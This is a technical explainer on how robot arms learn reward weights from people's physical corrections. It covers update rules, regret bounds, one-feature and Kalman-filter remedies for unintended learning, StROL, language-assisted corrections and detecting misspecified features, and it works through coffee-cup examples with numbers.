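The arm starts with a trajectory planned under the starting weights. At every time step it then does four things:

1. It follows its planned trajectory under impedance control.
2. It measures the person's torque and bends the plan to get the intended trajectory.
3. It updates the weights from the difference in features.
4. It plans a new trajectory under the new weights.

When nobody is touching the arm, U_h is zero, the two trajectories are identical, and the weights don't change. The robot updates the weights at every step while someone holds the arm, so a long press counts as many observations even if the person thinks of it as one.

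Losey and colleagues replan from the start of the task to the goal so that the person feels resistance when pushing the arm. Replanning from the arm's current position would save some computing, because the robot doesn't need the part of the path it has already covered. But the arm would then always be exactly on its plan, so the imaginary spring would never stretch and the arm would give way to the hand.

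With a plan from the start, the spring pulls the robot toward its position in the current plan. In the earlier example, holding a joint 0.2 radians away from the plan took a torque of 4 newton-meters. If the robot learns and its new plan passes 0.05 radians from where the person is holding the joint, the torque falls to 1 newton-meter, and the person can tell that little correction remains.

Knowing the robot's plan helps people give useful corrections. In a 2019 simulation, Losey and O'Malley tested a related robot that adjusts the parameters of its trajectory directly instead of learning a reward. When the simulated person reacted to the error in the robot's planned trajectory, the task cost was 14.7% of that of a robot that gave way without learning. When the person reacted only to where the arm was at that moment, it was 24.4%.

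Planning is the slowest part of the loop. In another of their simulations, where a two-jointed arm made a stirring motion, replanning took about 86 milliseconds each time, while the direct adjustment took 0.022 milliseconds. They wrote that more complex settings need over a second per plan, which in practice limited the learn-and-replan method to simple tasks with a few features.

### A push that lowers the cup and tilts it

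Suppose the coffee robot scores each path on three features: how short the path is, how close the cup stays to the table, and how upright the cup is. Higher is better for all three. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number wouldn't change which path is best, so the robot can fix the weight on shortness at 0.2 and learn the other two. Those start at 0 for closeness to the table and 0.02 for uprightness. The learning rate α is 0.5.

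The robot is following a short, high path. The person presses the arm down, and the pressure also turns the wrist a little. The planned path has totals of 0.2 for closeness and 0.6 for uprightness, and the intended trajectory has 0.5 and 0.5. The update is

- closeness: 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15
- uprightness: 0.02 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.03

The robot then chooses among three paths. Path A is the one it was already following.

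| Path | Shortness | Closeness | Uprightness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.172 | 0.247 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.166 | 0.256 |

Before the push, path A scores highest. Afterward, the robot switches to path C, which is low, as the person wanted, but tilts the cup. Path B is just as low and keeps the cup as upright as before.

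The small slip in the wrist caused this because the starting weight on uprightness was so close to zero. Once the weight is negative, the robot chooses a tilted cup over an upright one whenever the two paths are otherwise equal. It tilts the cup further than the person did, to 0.3 instead of 0.5, because the planner maximizes the score rather than reproducing the push.

Changing the learning rate α wouldn't help, because no value leads to path B. At 0.25 the robot stays on path A after this push, and at 0.26 it goes straight to path C. Several pushes with the same slant would also fail, because their effects add up along the same line. The robot needs a way to recognize that the person didn't mean to change the tilt, which the next section covers.

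### Older rules with the same form

Other researchers had derived nearly the same update in different ways. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studied systems, such as search engines, that show a user their best guess and get back something slightly better. For example, a user who skips the first result and clicks on the second and fourth has in effect proposed a better ranking. The paper's algorithm adds the improved result's features to the weights and subtracts the original's, which is the push update with α set to 1.

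They also proved how fast such a system learns. The proof measures regret, the reward lost by following the system's choice instead of the best one under the person's true reward. Suppose each correction recovers at least a fraction κ of the regret at that point. (Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α, but it has nothing to do with the learning rate.) In the robot's terms, the argument has two parts:

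- Each update adds Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) to the estimate θ̂. If the true weights are θ* and the estimate starts at zero, then after T corrections θ*·θ̂ equals the total true reward that all the corrections gained.
- The robot always shows the trajectory that is best under its current estimate, so each correction looks no better than the plan under that estimate. This keeps θ̂ from growing quickly. After T corrections its length is at most 2F√T, where F is the greatest possible length of the list of features.

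The total gain therefore can't exceed 2F‖θ*‖√T, and the average regret can't exceed 2F‖θ*‖/(κ√T). Quadrupling the number of corrections halves the limit on average regret. If corrections recover a tenth of the regret instead of all of it, that limit is ten times as high. Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in the worst case. Jain and colleagues applied the result to robot trajectories.

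So corrections don't have to be close to perfect, as long as they are improvements. Corrections that make things worse raise the limit on regret. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this on records of 16 students searching with Google, and found that rankings inferred from the students' clicks were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Pushes on a robot arm may well be less reliable, because a click identifies a particular result, while a push leaves the robot to construct most of the intended trajectory. The guarantee covers only cases where the constructed trajectory is better. It also applies only to the average over many corrections, so a robot can switch to the tilted path C after one push without violating the guarantee, even though the person then has to push again.

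In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to learn which terrain to avoid from full demonstrations of a route, because engineers could easily draw a good route but had trouble finding the terrain penalties that would produce it. Their method compares the features of the example with those of the planner's best route and shifts the weights toward the example. During learning, it also gives the planner's route a bonus for every place where it departs from the example. The example must score higher despite this bonus, so it ends up ahead of very different routes by a wide margin. Losey and colleagues describe their rule as analogous to the online form of this method without the bonus, with ξ_h in the role of the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues had also mentioned that the robot might see corrections of its suggested path instead of a complete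 correct one.

A demonstration is assumed to show what the planner should do, whereas a push is only assumed to be better than what the arm was doing. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also relies on this weaker assumption. It describes models trained on 876 corrections from 120 people to score a robot's behavior. One set of comparisons was based only on the assumption that the corrected motion was better than the rest of the plan it replaced. Models trained on these comparisons were particularly good at inferring the person's goal.

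### What the approximations cost

To measure how much performance the shortcuts lose, Losey and colleagues compared their method with a fuller solution in simulation. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. The fuller solution kept a probability for each possible weight instead of a single estimate. To make this feasible, they allowed only two weights, 0 and 1. The robot initially gave the correct value, 1, a probability of 10%.

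In the main version, the simulated person guided the robot back to the preferred path whenever it strayed too far. The fuller solution learned faster and had less regret than the fast method, partly because the person corrected it at one fewer time step. In another version, the person chose pushes according to the noisily rational model, as both robots assumed. Normalized regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and about 13% higher, at 0.62, for the fast method. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible next to the gap between either method and an arm that doesn't learn.

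That seems fair for this task, but the comparison is narrow, with only one unknown weight. The fuller solution also separates estimation from control, so the simulation doesn't measure how much worse that approximation makes the results. The researchers set the learning rate so that, when the person followed the model, the first update would match the fuller solution's first change in belief, but a designer working on a real arm has no such reference.

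A second simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn at all once it has the intended trajectory, since it could simply follow it. Two robots carried coffee past a laptop and bent their paths in the same way after each push. The deforming robot adopted the bent path as its new plan. The learning robot used it to update the weight on the laptop feature and then planned again from start to goal. The learning robot got by with the four corrections mentioned earlier, while the deforming robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person. (One sentence in the paper has the effort the wrong way around, but its graph and conclusions agree that learning took less.)

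The designer had already given the learning robot a laptop feature, which gave it an advantage because it only had to learn the weight. Deforming works without any features, so a robot that uses it can still respond to a person whose concern the designer never thought of.

### Reading several pushes together

The derivation treats each push as independent evidence about θ. This is reasonable if every push improves the trajectory on its own, but some corrections make sense only as part of a series. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li et al., 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries toward a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm toward the dry side changes the distance between the arms and deforms the bag,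 so the person then moves the second arm to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second infers that the shape of the bag doesn't matter.

Their robot instead scores the whole series of K pushes. Each push bends the trajectory left by the one before it, giving ξ_h¹, ξ_h² and so on. For each candidate θ the robot calculates

D(θ) = Σ ρ^(K−t) R(ξ_hᵗ; θ) − γ Σ ‖u_hᵗ‖²

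The first sum runs over the trajectories after each push, and ρ, usually below 1, gives older ones less weight. The second sum is the person's total effort, weighted by γ. The first sum includes intermediate trajectories because people generally won't crush the groceries even to save a push.

A high D isn't enough to favor a candidate, because some rewards are easy to satisfy. The robot therefore compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that a person with weights θ could have achieved in at most K pushes (a skipped push leaves the trajectory as it was and costs no effort):

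P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Reaching the dry side earns 1 point, a squeezed bag subtracts 0.5 for someone who cares about its shape, and each push subtracts 0.2 for effort. Older trajectories get full weight. The first push sends the bag to the dry side but squeezes it, and the second restores its shape.

| | D, the actual pushes | D*, the best possible | exp(D − D*) |
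|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the bag's shape | 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Doesn't care | 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.82 |

The series of pushes is evidence that the person cares about the shape, even though the pushes earn a higher score under the second reward. Someone with that reward would have stopped after one push. Someone who cares about the shape could not have done better, since squeezing the bag briefly was unavoidable.

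Finding D* is slow because the robot has to search over both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues compute it before the task starts, by trying random push times and optimizing the forces for each. The robot stores the result for every candidate θ, so while the person is pushing it only has to calculate D, which is quick.

Nine people corrected a real pair of robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to identify which of three rewards they had been asked to convey. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the series of corrections as a whole and 31% when it treated them as independent, about the same as guessing. A third method used only the final trajectory and was right 53% of the time. It couldn't learn anything until the task was over.

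The researchers chose a task in which no single push could be right, so the gap will be smaller elsewhere. In a browser-based simulation with 15 people, looking only at the final trajectory worked about as well as considering the series when people corrected one robot, but much worse when they corrected two. The method also relies on a short list of candidate rewards, each with its own stored D*. The simple update rule needs no such list and can reach any combination of weights, including ones like the coffee robot's that nobody would have listed.

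## When a push changes more than the person meant

In the coffee example, one press on the arm lowered the cup but also turned the wrist slightly, so the robot learned to prefer a tilted cup. This is unintended learning, a change in the learned reward that the person did not mean to cause. People can't easily avoid it by pushing more carefully, because pushing a seven-jointed arm usually moves several joints at once. Researchers have instead changed how the robot learns from the push.

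### Updating one feature at a time

The simplest remedy is to assume that the person is trying to change only one feature at a time. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues first proposed this in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, announced the paper in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Losey and colleagues later gave the full derivation.

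The robot has to guess which feature the person meant. It starts from what an ideal correction of each feature would look like. If the person wanted a different weight on feature i, the robot's best path would change, and its feature totals would move in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ̂_i

J_i is a list with one number per feature, which says how much that feature's total changes when weight i rises slightly. The push itself produced the change ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). The robot assumes that

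P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

and picks the feature i that makes the observed change most probable. The absolute value is there because the person may want either more or less of the feature.

Calculating J_i during a push is too slow, since the robot would have to work out how its best path responds to every weight. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, and by a similar amount for every feature. J_i then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

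In the coffee example, the press raised closeness to the table by 0.3 and lowered uprightness by 0.1. Closeness changed more, so the robot raises the weight on closeness from 0 to 0.15 and leaves the weight on uprightness at 0.02.

| Path | Score if both weights change | Score if only closeness changes |
|---|---|---|
| A (high, upright) | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| B (low, upright) | 0.247 | 0.277 |
| C (low, tilted) | 0.256 | 0.271 |

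The robot now takes path B, which it could not do under the old rule at any learning rate. The choice of feature applies only to the current time step, so the person can lower the cup and then straighten it within the same motion.

### When the largest change is the wrong one

The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. Suppose the person's grip slips, so the press raises closeness by only 0.2 and lowers uprightness by 0.4. The robot infers that the press was about tilt. It lowers the weight on uprightness to −0.18, leaves the weight on closeness at 0, and switches to path C. The cup is now low, but only because the tilted path happens to be a low one. The robot has learned nothing about height, though the person might think it has understood.

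The full rule, which includes J_i, can do better here. Suppose that this arm tends to turn its wrist when it reaches lower. Each unit of weight added to closeness might then raise closeness by 1 and lower uprightness by 0.5, so that J is (1, −0.5) for closeness. For uprightness, J might be (−0.5, 0.5). The slipped press scores |0.2 + 0.2| = 0.4 for closeness and |−0.1 − 0.2| = 0.3 for uprightness, so the robot picks closeness. The robot should expect some tilt from a person who wants the cup lower, but the simplified rule ignores this link between reaching lower and tilting.

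The simplified rule also depends heavily on how the designer scales the features. Suppose a press lowers the cup by 10 centimeters and tilts it by 15 degrees. If the designer scales height over a range of 50 centimeters and tilt over 90 degrees, the scaled changes are 0.20 for height and 0.17 for tilt, so the robot learns about height. If the height range were 100 centimeters, the height change would be only 0.10, and the robot would learn about tilt instead. When the robot updates every weight, scaling affects only the size of each step, but under the simplified rule it determines which weight changes. Losey and colleagues normalize their features to have the same sensitivity. This is stricter than having every feature run from 0 to 1, because a feature may use only a small part of its range in practice.

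### Tests with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. A point robot carried coffee across a plane, and its reward depended on path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and didn't care how close it came to them. When this person steered perfectly, the two rules gave identical results. In a more realistic version, the person's actions were noisy and tended to pull the cup toward their own body. The person then had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one. When it updated every weight, the robot learned early on to move close to the person, who spent the second half of the task undoing this.

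The saving of about a third comes from errors that suit the rule, in which an accidental pull accompanies a larger deliberate change. To see whether real pushes follow this pattern, the researchers asked 12 people, 11 with technical backgrounds, to correct a real robot arm carrying a cup in two tasks. The weight on distance from the table was wrong in both tasks, and the weight on the cup's angle was also wrong in one. Each participant did both tasks with both rules.

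| Updating one weight, compared with updating all | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Distance from the table on the learned path | Worse | Better |
| Cup angle on the learned path | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

So the rule protected the cup weight in the simpler task, as intended, but the robot did worse on the one thing the person was trying to teach it. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as the teaching gets harder. A more specific explanation may be that the robot discards what a push showed about height whenever the wrist turns more than the cup drops. If the tilt was already right, that time step is wasted, but if the tilt also needs fixing, the robot may still learn something useful from it.

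Participants rated the one-weight robot as better at learning what they meant (p = 0.031) and less likely to need a correction undone (p < 0.01). But they didn't feel more successful at teaching it, and the study found no significant difference in how long or how hard they pushed. The rule also had no significant overall effect on the regret of the path the arm actually followed. The large improvement in simulation didn't carry over to people, at least in a study this small. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so they may have corrected one thing at a time without being told to. That would make the rule's assumption more accurate for them than for a stranger who grabs the arm.

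### Keeping track of uncertainty

The one-feature rule treats every weight as equally open to change. A robot that tracks how sure it is of each weight could protect the ones it is already sure of. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes an arm away from a laptop near a table region. The push moves the arm away from both, so a robot that keeps only a single best estimate of the weights learns to avoid both. The robot should be confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure about the table, which the person may be happy for it to cross.

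They get this behavior from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, and each correction is a measurement. The update looks familiar:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The gain K replaces the learning rate α. For a single weight, it is

K = (p + m)h / (h²(p + m) + n)

and after each correction the robot updates its uncertainty with

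p ← (1 − Kh)(p + m)

Here p is the variance of the robot's estimate, so a large p means the robot is unsure. The number m allows for drift in what the person wants between corrections, and n is the variance of the noise in the corrections. The number h measures how much the feature's total on the best path changes when the weight changes. With several weights, these quantities become matrices, and the columns of the matrix for h are the directions J_i that the one-feature rule leaves out to save time.

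With h, p and n at 1 and no drift, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. The robot adjusts less to each new correction as evidence accumulates, unlike one that uses the simple update. Some drift keeps the gain above zero, so the robot can still adapt if the person changes their mind.

Suppose the coffee robot is unsure about the closeness weight (p = 1) but quite sure about the uprightness weight (p = 0.01). If h is 1 for each weight and neither weight affects the other's feature, the gains are 0.5 for closeness and about 0.01 for uprightness. After the original press, the closeness weight rises to 0.15 as before, but the uprightness weight falls only from 0.02 to 0.019.

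| How the robot learns | Press with a slight tilt | Press with a large tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Updates all weights | Path C | Path C |
| Updates the feature that changed most | Path B | Path C |
| Kalman filter, equally unsure of both weights | Path C | Path C |
| Kalman filter, already sure of uprightness | Path B | Path B |

The filter handles even the slipped press, but only if the robot was already sure that the cup should stay upright. If it starts equally unsure of both weights, it makes the same mistake as the simplest rule. Misplaced confidence also slows learning. If the person wanted the cup tilted, and each push lowered uprightness by 0.4, the confident robot would need six pushes before the weight turned negative.

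The filter assumes more about the person than the earlier rules do. Losey and O'Malley model the person as aiming for the best possible path and missing it by random errors that average out to zero. Wang points out that a correction may only be an acceptable recovery, not the path the person would have chosen from the start. And if the person's wrist always turns the same way, the errors don't average out. The formula for p doesn't include the correction itself, so the robot becomes more confident with every push, even if all the pushes are biased in the same direction.

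Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on simulated people who violated its assumptions. The robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a table in 48 possible layouts. After each attempt, the simulated person moved only the waypoint furthest from where they wanted it, toward its proper place. Over 100 runs, the robot with the filter learned faster and had less regret than one using the simple update with a comparable learning rate. This shows that the filter tolerates incomplete corrections. It is weaker evidence that the filter tolerates accidental ones, because the simulated person always moved the waypoint toward the right path. Losey and O'Malley did not run a study with real people.

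The robot can also use its uncertainty to choose what to learn next. Because p doesn't depend on what the person does, the robot can calculate in advance how much a correction in each layout would reduce p. In the simulations, a robot that was unsure about the table chose to start near it, where a small change in the weight would change the robot's path. Choosing layouts this way helped most when the robot already knew one preference well but not the other. Once people stop correcting it, the robot can plan for unfavorable weights within one standard deviation of its estimate, much as the cautious robot in inverse reward design does, and so avoid the table until someone shows it otherwise.

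### Training the learning rule itself

Both methods so far rely on a designer to work out how people make mistakes and write a rule to match. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) train the rule on simulated mistakes instead. They treat learning as a control problem, where each push changes the robot's weights and the aim is to bring them to the person's true weights, θ*.

Let e = θ* − θ̂ be the current error and s the step that a push causes in the weights. The new error is e − s, which is smaller than the old one if ‖e − s‖² < ‖e‖². Multiplying this out gives

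‖s‖² − 2(e · s) < 0

The step reduces the error only if it points roughly toward the true weights and isn't too long. If a single weight is 0.3 too low, any increase of less than 0.6 reduces the error, but a larger one overshoots and makes the error larger. A person who pushes too hard can therefore make a robot arm alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it. Mehta and colleagues use the term "basin of attraction" for the set of pushes that reduce the error, and they try to make this set as large as possible.

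They keep the designer's learning rule and add a correction from a small neural network to each step. Training the network requires a prior over what people are likely to want and a model of how people push. A program draws true weights from the prior, finds the action that would best teach those weights, adds noise to it, and adjusts the network to make ‖s‖² − 2(e · s) as low as possible over many examples. This training happens before the robot interacts with anyone. The correction can't be larger than the original step, so the designer's rule keeps some influence.

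The aim of training is stricter than the condition for convergence, and it needs to be. Suppose the coffee drinker's true weights are 0.3 for closeness and 0.02 for uprightness. The original press moved the robot's weights by 0.15 and −0.05, so ‖s‖² = 0.025 and 2(e · s) = 0.09. The condition holds and the robot's weights are closer to the true ones, but this same step made the robot tilt the cup. The training objective is lowest when s equals e, which takes the robot to the true weights in one step. If the prior contains people who want a low, upright cup and nobody who wants it tilted, the network can learn to treat a slight tilt as an accident.

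In simulations of a robot arm and of highway driving, StROL performed better than both the all-features and one-feature rules when the simulated people behaved as they had in training. With much more noise and bias, it still performed better on the arm but did about as well as most of the other methods on the highway. When the people's preferences came from a different prior, it performed about as well as the others in both settings.

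Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real arm how to carry a cup around a plate and a pitcher. People spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL than with the one-feature rule, and the final regret was lower. StROL also beat a method, covered in the next section, that ignores corrections its features can't explain. With the two older methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, and others kept correcting for a long time with little improvement. But the researchers had included the goals of two of the three tasks in the prior, and the significance tests combine all three tasks. The study is good evidence that StROL helps when the designer can guess what people want, but weaker evidence that it helps people with unexpected preferences. Mehta and colleagues warn that an unlimited correction could stop someone from teaching the robot anything outside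 the prior.

### Getting more than a push

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses what people say while they correct the robot to work out which feature they meant. A language model picks out the features that the words refer to, and the robot treats the weights on all other features as almost certain, so the push barely changes them. This is the confident Kalman filter from the coffee example, except that the confidence comes from the person's words and lasts for one correction. The language model also proposes how far each weight should move.

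One simulated version used the words only to select features, which tests how much the robot gains from knowing what the push was about. The figures are errors in the learned weights, so lower is better.

| What the robot learns from | Arm avoiding a block | Car avoiding a cone and a puddle |
|---|---|---|
| The push alone | 0.1018 | 0.5941 |
| The push, for the features mentioned | 0.1000 | 0.3034 |
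| The push and the proposed changes | 0.0444 | 0.0761 |

Selecting the features nearly halved the error in the driving task but made almost no difference for the arm. Even when the robot guesses the right feature, much of the problem can remain, because the size of the push is a poor guide to how much the person cares about that feature. Abi Nader and colleagues did not compare their method with the one-feature rule, the 2018 Kalman filter or StROL, so their results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

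In the arm simulation, the proposed changes worked just as well when the update left out the push, although the language model's input had included how the push changed each feature. Real people were less precise in a driving study with 15 non-experts. They said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features, and one person said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle. Combining words with steering gave significantly less error than either alone. Processing the speech took roughly three to six seconds per correction, which is a long time in a 15-second motion like the one in the first cup-carrying study.

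The robot can also ask people about features it is unsure of, as Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) show for full demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. If people keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot tells them it is unsure about the laptop and requests demonstrations with that in mind. Merker and colleagues judge whether a feature varies unusually much by comparing the demonstrations with simulated paths that do or don't optimize that feature, which avoids the scaling problem of the one-feature rule. In their study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot.

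Some ambiguity remains no matter how the robot processes the push. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup beside a laptop and moved the arm away from the laptop. Every such motion also moved the arm away from the cup, and none of the four models they trained identified which object mattered. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. From this, one of the models learned that the laptop was the object that mattered. The researchers produced all these examples themselves and have not yet studied when people would rather move the laptop than the robot.

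## When the reward cannot express what the person wants

In the coffee example so far, some choice of weights has always matched what the person wanted. Now suppose the robot measures only the cup's distance from the table, and a person pushes the arm because the cup is tilted. No weight on that distance can express a preference for an upright cup. This problem, where no choice of weights can express what the person wants, is called misspecification.

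*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learned from such pushes anyway. The pushes that straightened the cup also changed its height a little. The robot could measure only height, so it attributed every push to height and learned a false preference about it, and the arm's path began to oscillate. When the person instead corrected the height itself, by pressing the arm toward the table, the same learning rule brought the weight on height close to its correct value.

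*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the first version of this work, gives another example. A woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. It detects only that the cup has come closer to the table, so it carries the cup lower from then on. Updating one feature at a time, the remedy for accidental changes, can't prevent this because the robot lacks the feature she cares about.

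### Why uncertainty about the weights doesn't help

A robot that keeps a probability for every possible weight makes the same mistake, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose it has two candidates, a person who wants the cup low and a person who doesn't care about height. Someone straightens the cup and drags it slightly down. This push might have a probability of 0.002 if the person wants the cup low and 0.0005 if they don't care. Both candidates predict the push badly, but if the robot started with even odds, it now gives a probability of 0.002/(0.002 + 0.0005), or 80%, to the person wanting the cup low. A second push of the same kind raises this to 94%.

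To let the robot conclude that neither candidate is right, Bobu and colleagues have it consider different values of β, the measure of reliability in the noisily rational model. At β = 0 all pushes are equally likely, so if there are 100 possible pushes, each has a probability of 0.01, which is higher than the observed push has under either candidate. Starting from equal odds on all three possibilities, the robot now assigns a probability of 80% to the push having nothing to do with height, 16% to the person wanting the cup low, and 4% to the person not caring.

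In the full method, the robot estimates β and the weights together:

P(θ, β | push) ∝ P(push | θ, β) P(θ, β)

Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probability of a push unchanged, so the size of β is meaningful only if the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues therefore set the norm of the weight vector θ to 1. If some θ then fits the person's behavior at a high β, the robot's features can explain that behavior. They probably can't if every θ fits best at a low β.

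### Twelve people carry coffee past a laptop

When a robot learns from full demonstrations, it can do this calculation afterward, so Bobu and colleagues could test the method with few approximations. They asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It couldn't consider every path a person might take, so it used a sample of 1,500 paths planned under random weights.

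| Instruction | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights at a high β from 10 of the 12 people; the right weights at a lower β from all 12 together |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear weights, and the lowest values of β |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different start | No | "Avoid the laptop" at a high β from some people; a low β from others and from all 12 together |
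| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one person; the right weights from all 12 together |

The method worked as intended in the first two cases. In the third, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot was confident but wrong. In the last case, the robot had the right feature but treated most people's motions as noise. Its reward added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path drops straight to the table and skims along it, while most people lowered the cup gradually.

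Pooling the demonstrations helped with both problems because each person moved differently. One person teaching a robot at home would probably provide less variety than 12 strangers.

### How efficient was the push?

A robot can't do this much calculation while someone is holding its arm. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides what features the path should have, then pushes no harder than necessary to get them. The robot measures how the push changed the features and searches for the smallest push, u_H*, that would have had the same effect. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something other than these features.

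Under the noisily rational model, the probability of the push depends on β as

P(u_H | β) ∝ β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ says how much the person minds the effort. A high β makes wasted effort very unlikely and efficient pushes more likely. The β that makes the observed push most probable is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²))

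Suppose a person pushes in three dimensions, so k = 3, and only the downward part of the push lowers the cup. Let λ = 0.5 and the push's squared size be 4. If the person pushes about 9 degrees away from straight down, the smallest push with the same effect has a squared size of 3.9, so β̂ = 3/(2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 30. At 60 degrees, the smallest push with the same effect has a squared size of only 1, so β̂ = 3/(2 × 0.5 × 3) = 1. Three-quarters of the second push's squared size came from its sideways part, which wanting a lower cup doesn't explain.

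These values mean little by themselves, since doubling λ would halve them. To find normal values, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 other people to correct the arm once per run. Each person deliberately changed the cup's distance from the table, its distance from them or its angle. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterward, the researchers calculated β̂ as if the robot had only some of the features, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

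β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values close to 0, while explained ones varied widely, because some people corrected the arm more skillfully than others. Even the unexplained pushes caused noticeable changes in the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from all of them would have acquired false preferences.

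### Scaling the update

From this data the researchers fitted two curves for each feature, showing how often each value of β̂ occurs for explained and for unexplained pushes. With even starting odds, the probability that a push is explained is

p = f₁(β̂) / (f₁(β̂) + f₀(β̂))

where f₁ is the curve for explained pushes and f₀ the one for unexplained pushes. If a β̂ of 30 is nine times as common among explained pushes, p is 0.9. If a β̂ of 1 is four times as common among unexplained pushes, p is 0.2. (These ratios are invented.)

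The robot then makes the usual update, scaled by a number w between 0 and 1:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

w = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

L₁ is exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))), which measures how well the new weights account for the feature change. L₀ measures how well random variation around the robot's own path accounts for that change. Because L₁ depends on the new weights, the robot must solve for them numerically. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, w is p. With α at 0.5, a push that raises closeness to the table by 0.3 would normally add 0.15 to the weight. The efficient push adds 0.135 and the sideways one adds 0.03.

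The method needs careful tuning. If the designer makes the random variation in L₀ far too wide or far too narrow, L₀ shrinks toward zero and the robot learns from every correction again. Bobu and colleagues used the calibration data to set the width, but had no automatic way to choose it. Small updates can also add up, so five sideways pushes would move the weight as far as one ordinary update.

### Testing the scaled update

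Another 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants did every task with both the ordinary update and the scaled one, without being told how either worked. Before each task they saw the wrong path and the path they should teach. When the robot lacked the feature, they were also told to correct any unwanted side effects.

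| Scaled update compared with ordinary update | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter (p = 0.0025) |

Here regret is the difference in features between the path the arm followed and the ideal one. Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the scaled update, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to straighten the cup under either rule, and the scaled update only stops it from learning something false about height.

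The study's conditions suited the method because the calibration data came from the same kind of robot arm and from people correcting the same two features. The researchers also chose what each person should correct, so the study doesn't show how often the curves would mislead a robot in a home, where people may push it for reasons the calibration didn't cover.

### When a rich set of features hides the problem

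Perhaps the biggest limitation Bobu and colleagues see in their method is that a robot can explain a push quite well and still be wrong about the reason for it. A person might press the arm straight down to keep it clear of a lamp. That is also an efficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is high and the robot learns to prefer a low cup. Adding features can make this worse. The robot calculates β̂ separately for each feature, so every extra feature adds another direction in which a push looks efficient, and a push made for a reason unknown to the robot is more likely to fall near one of these directions.

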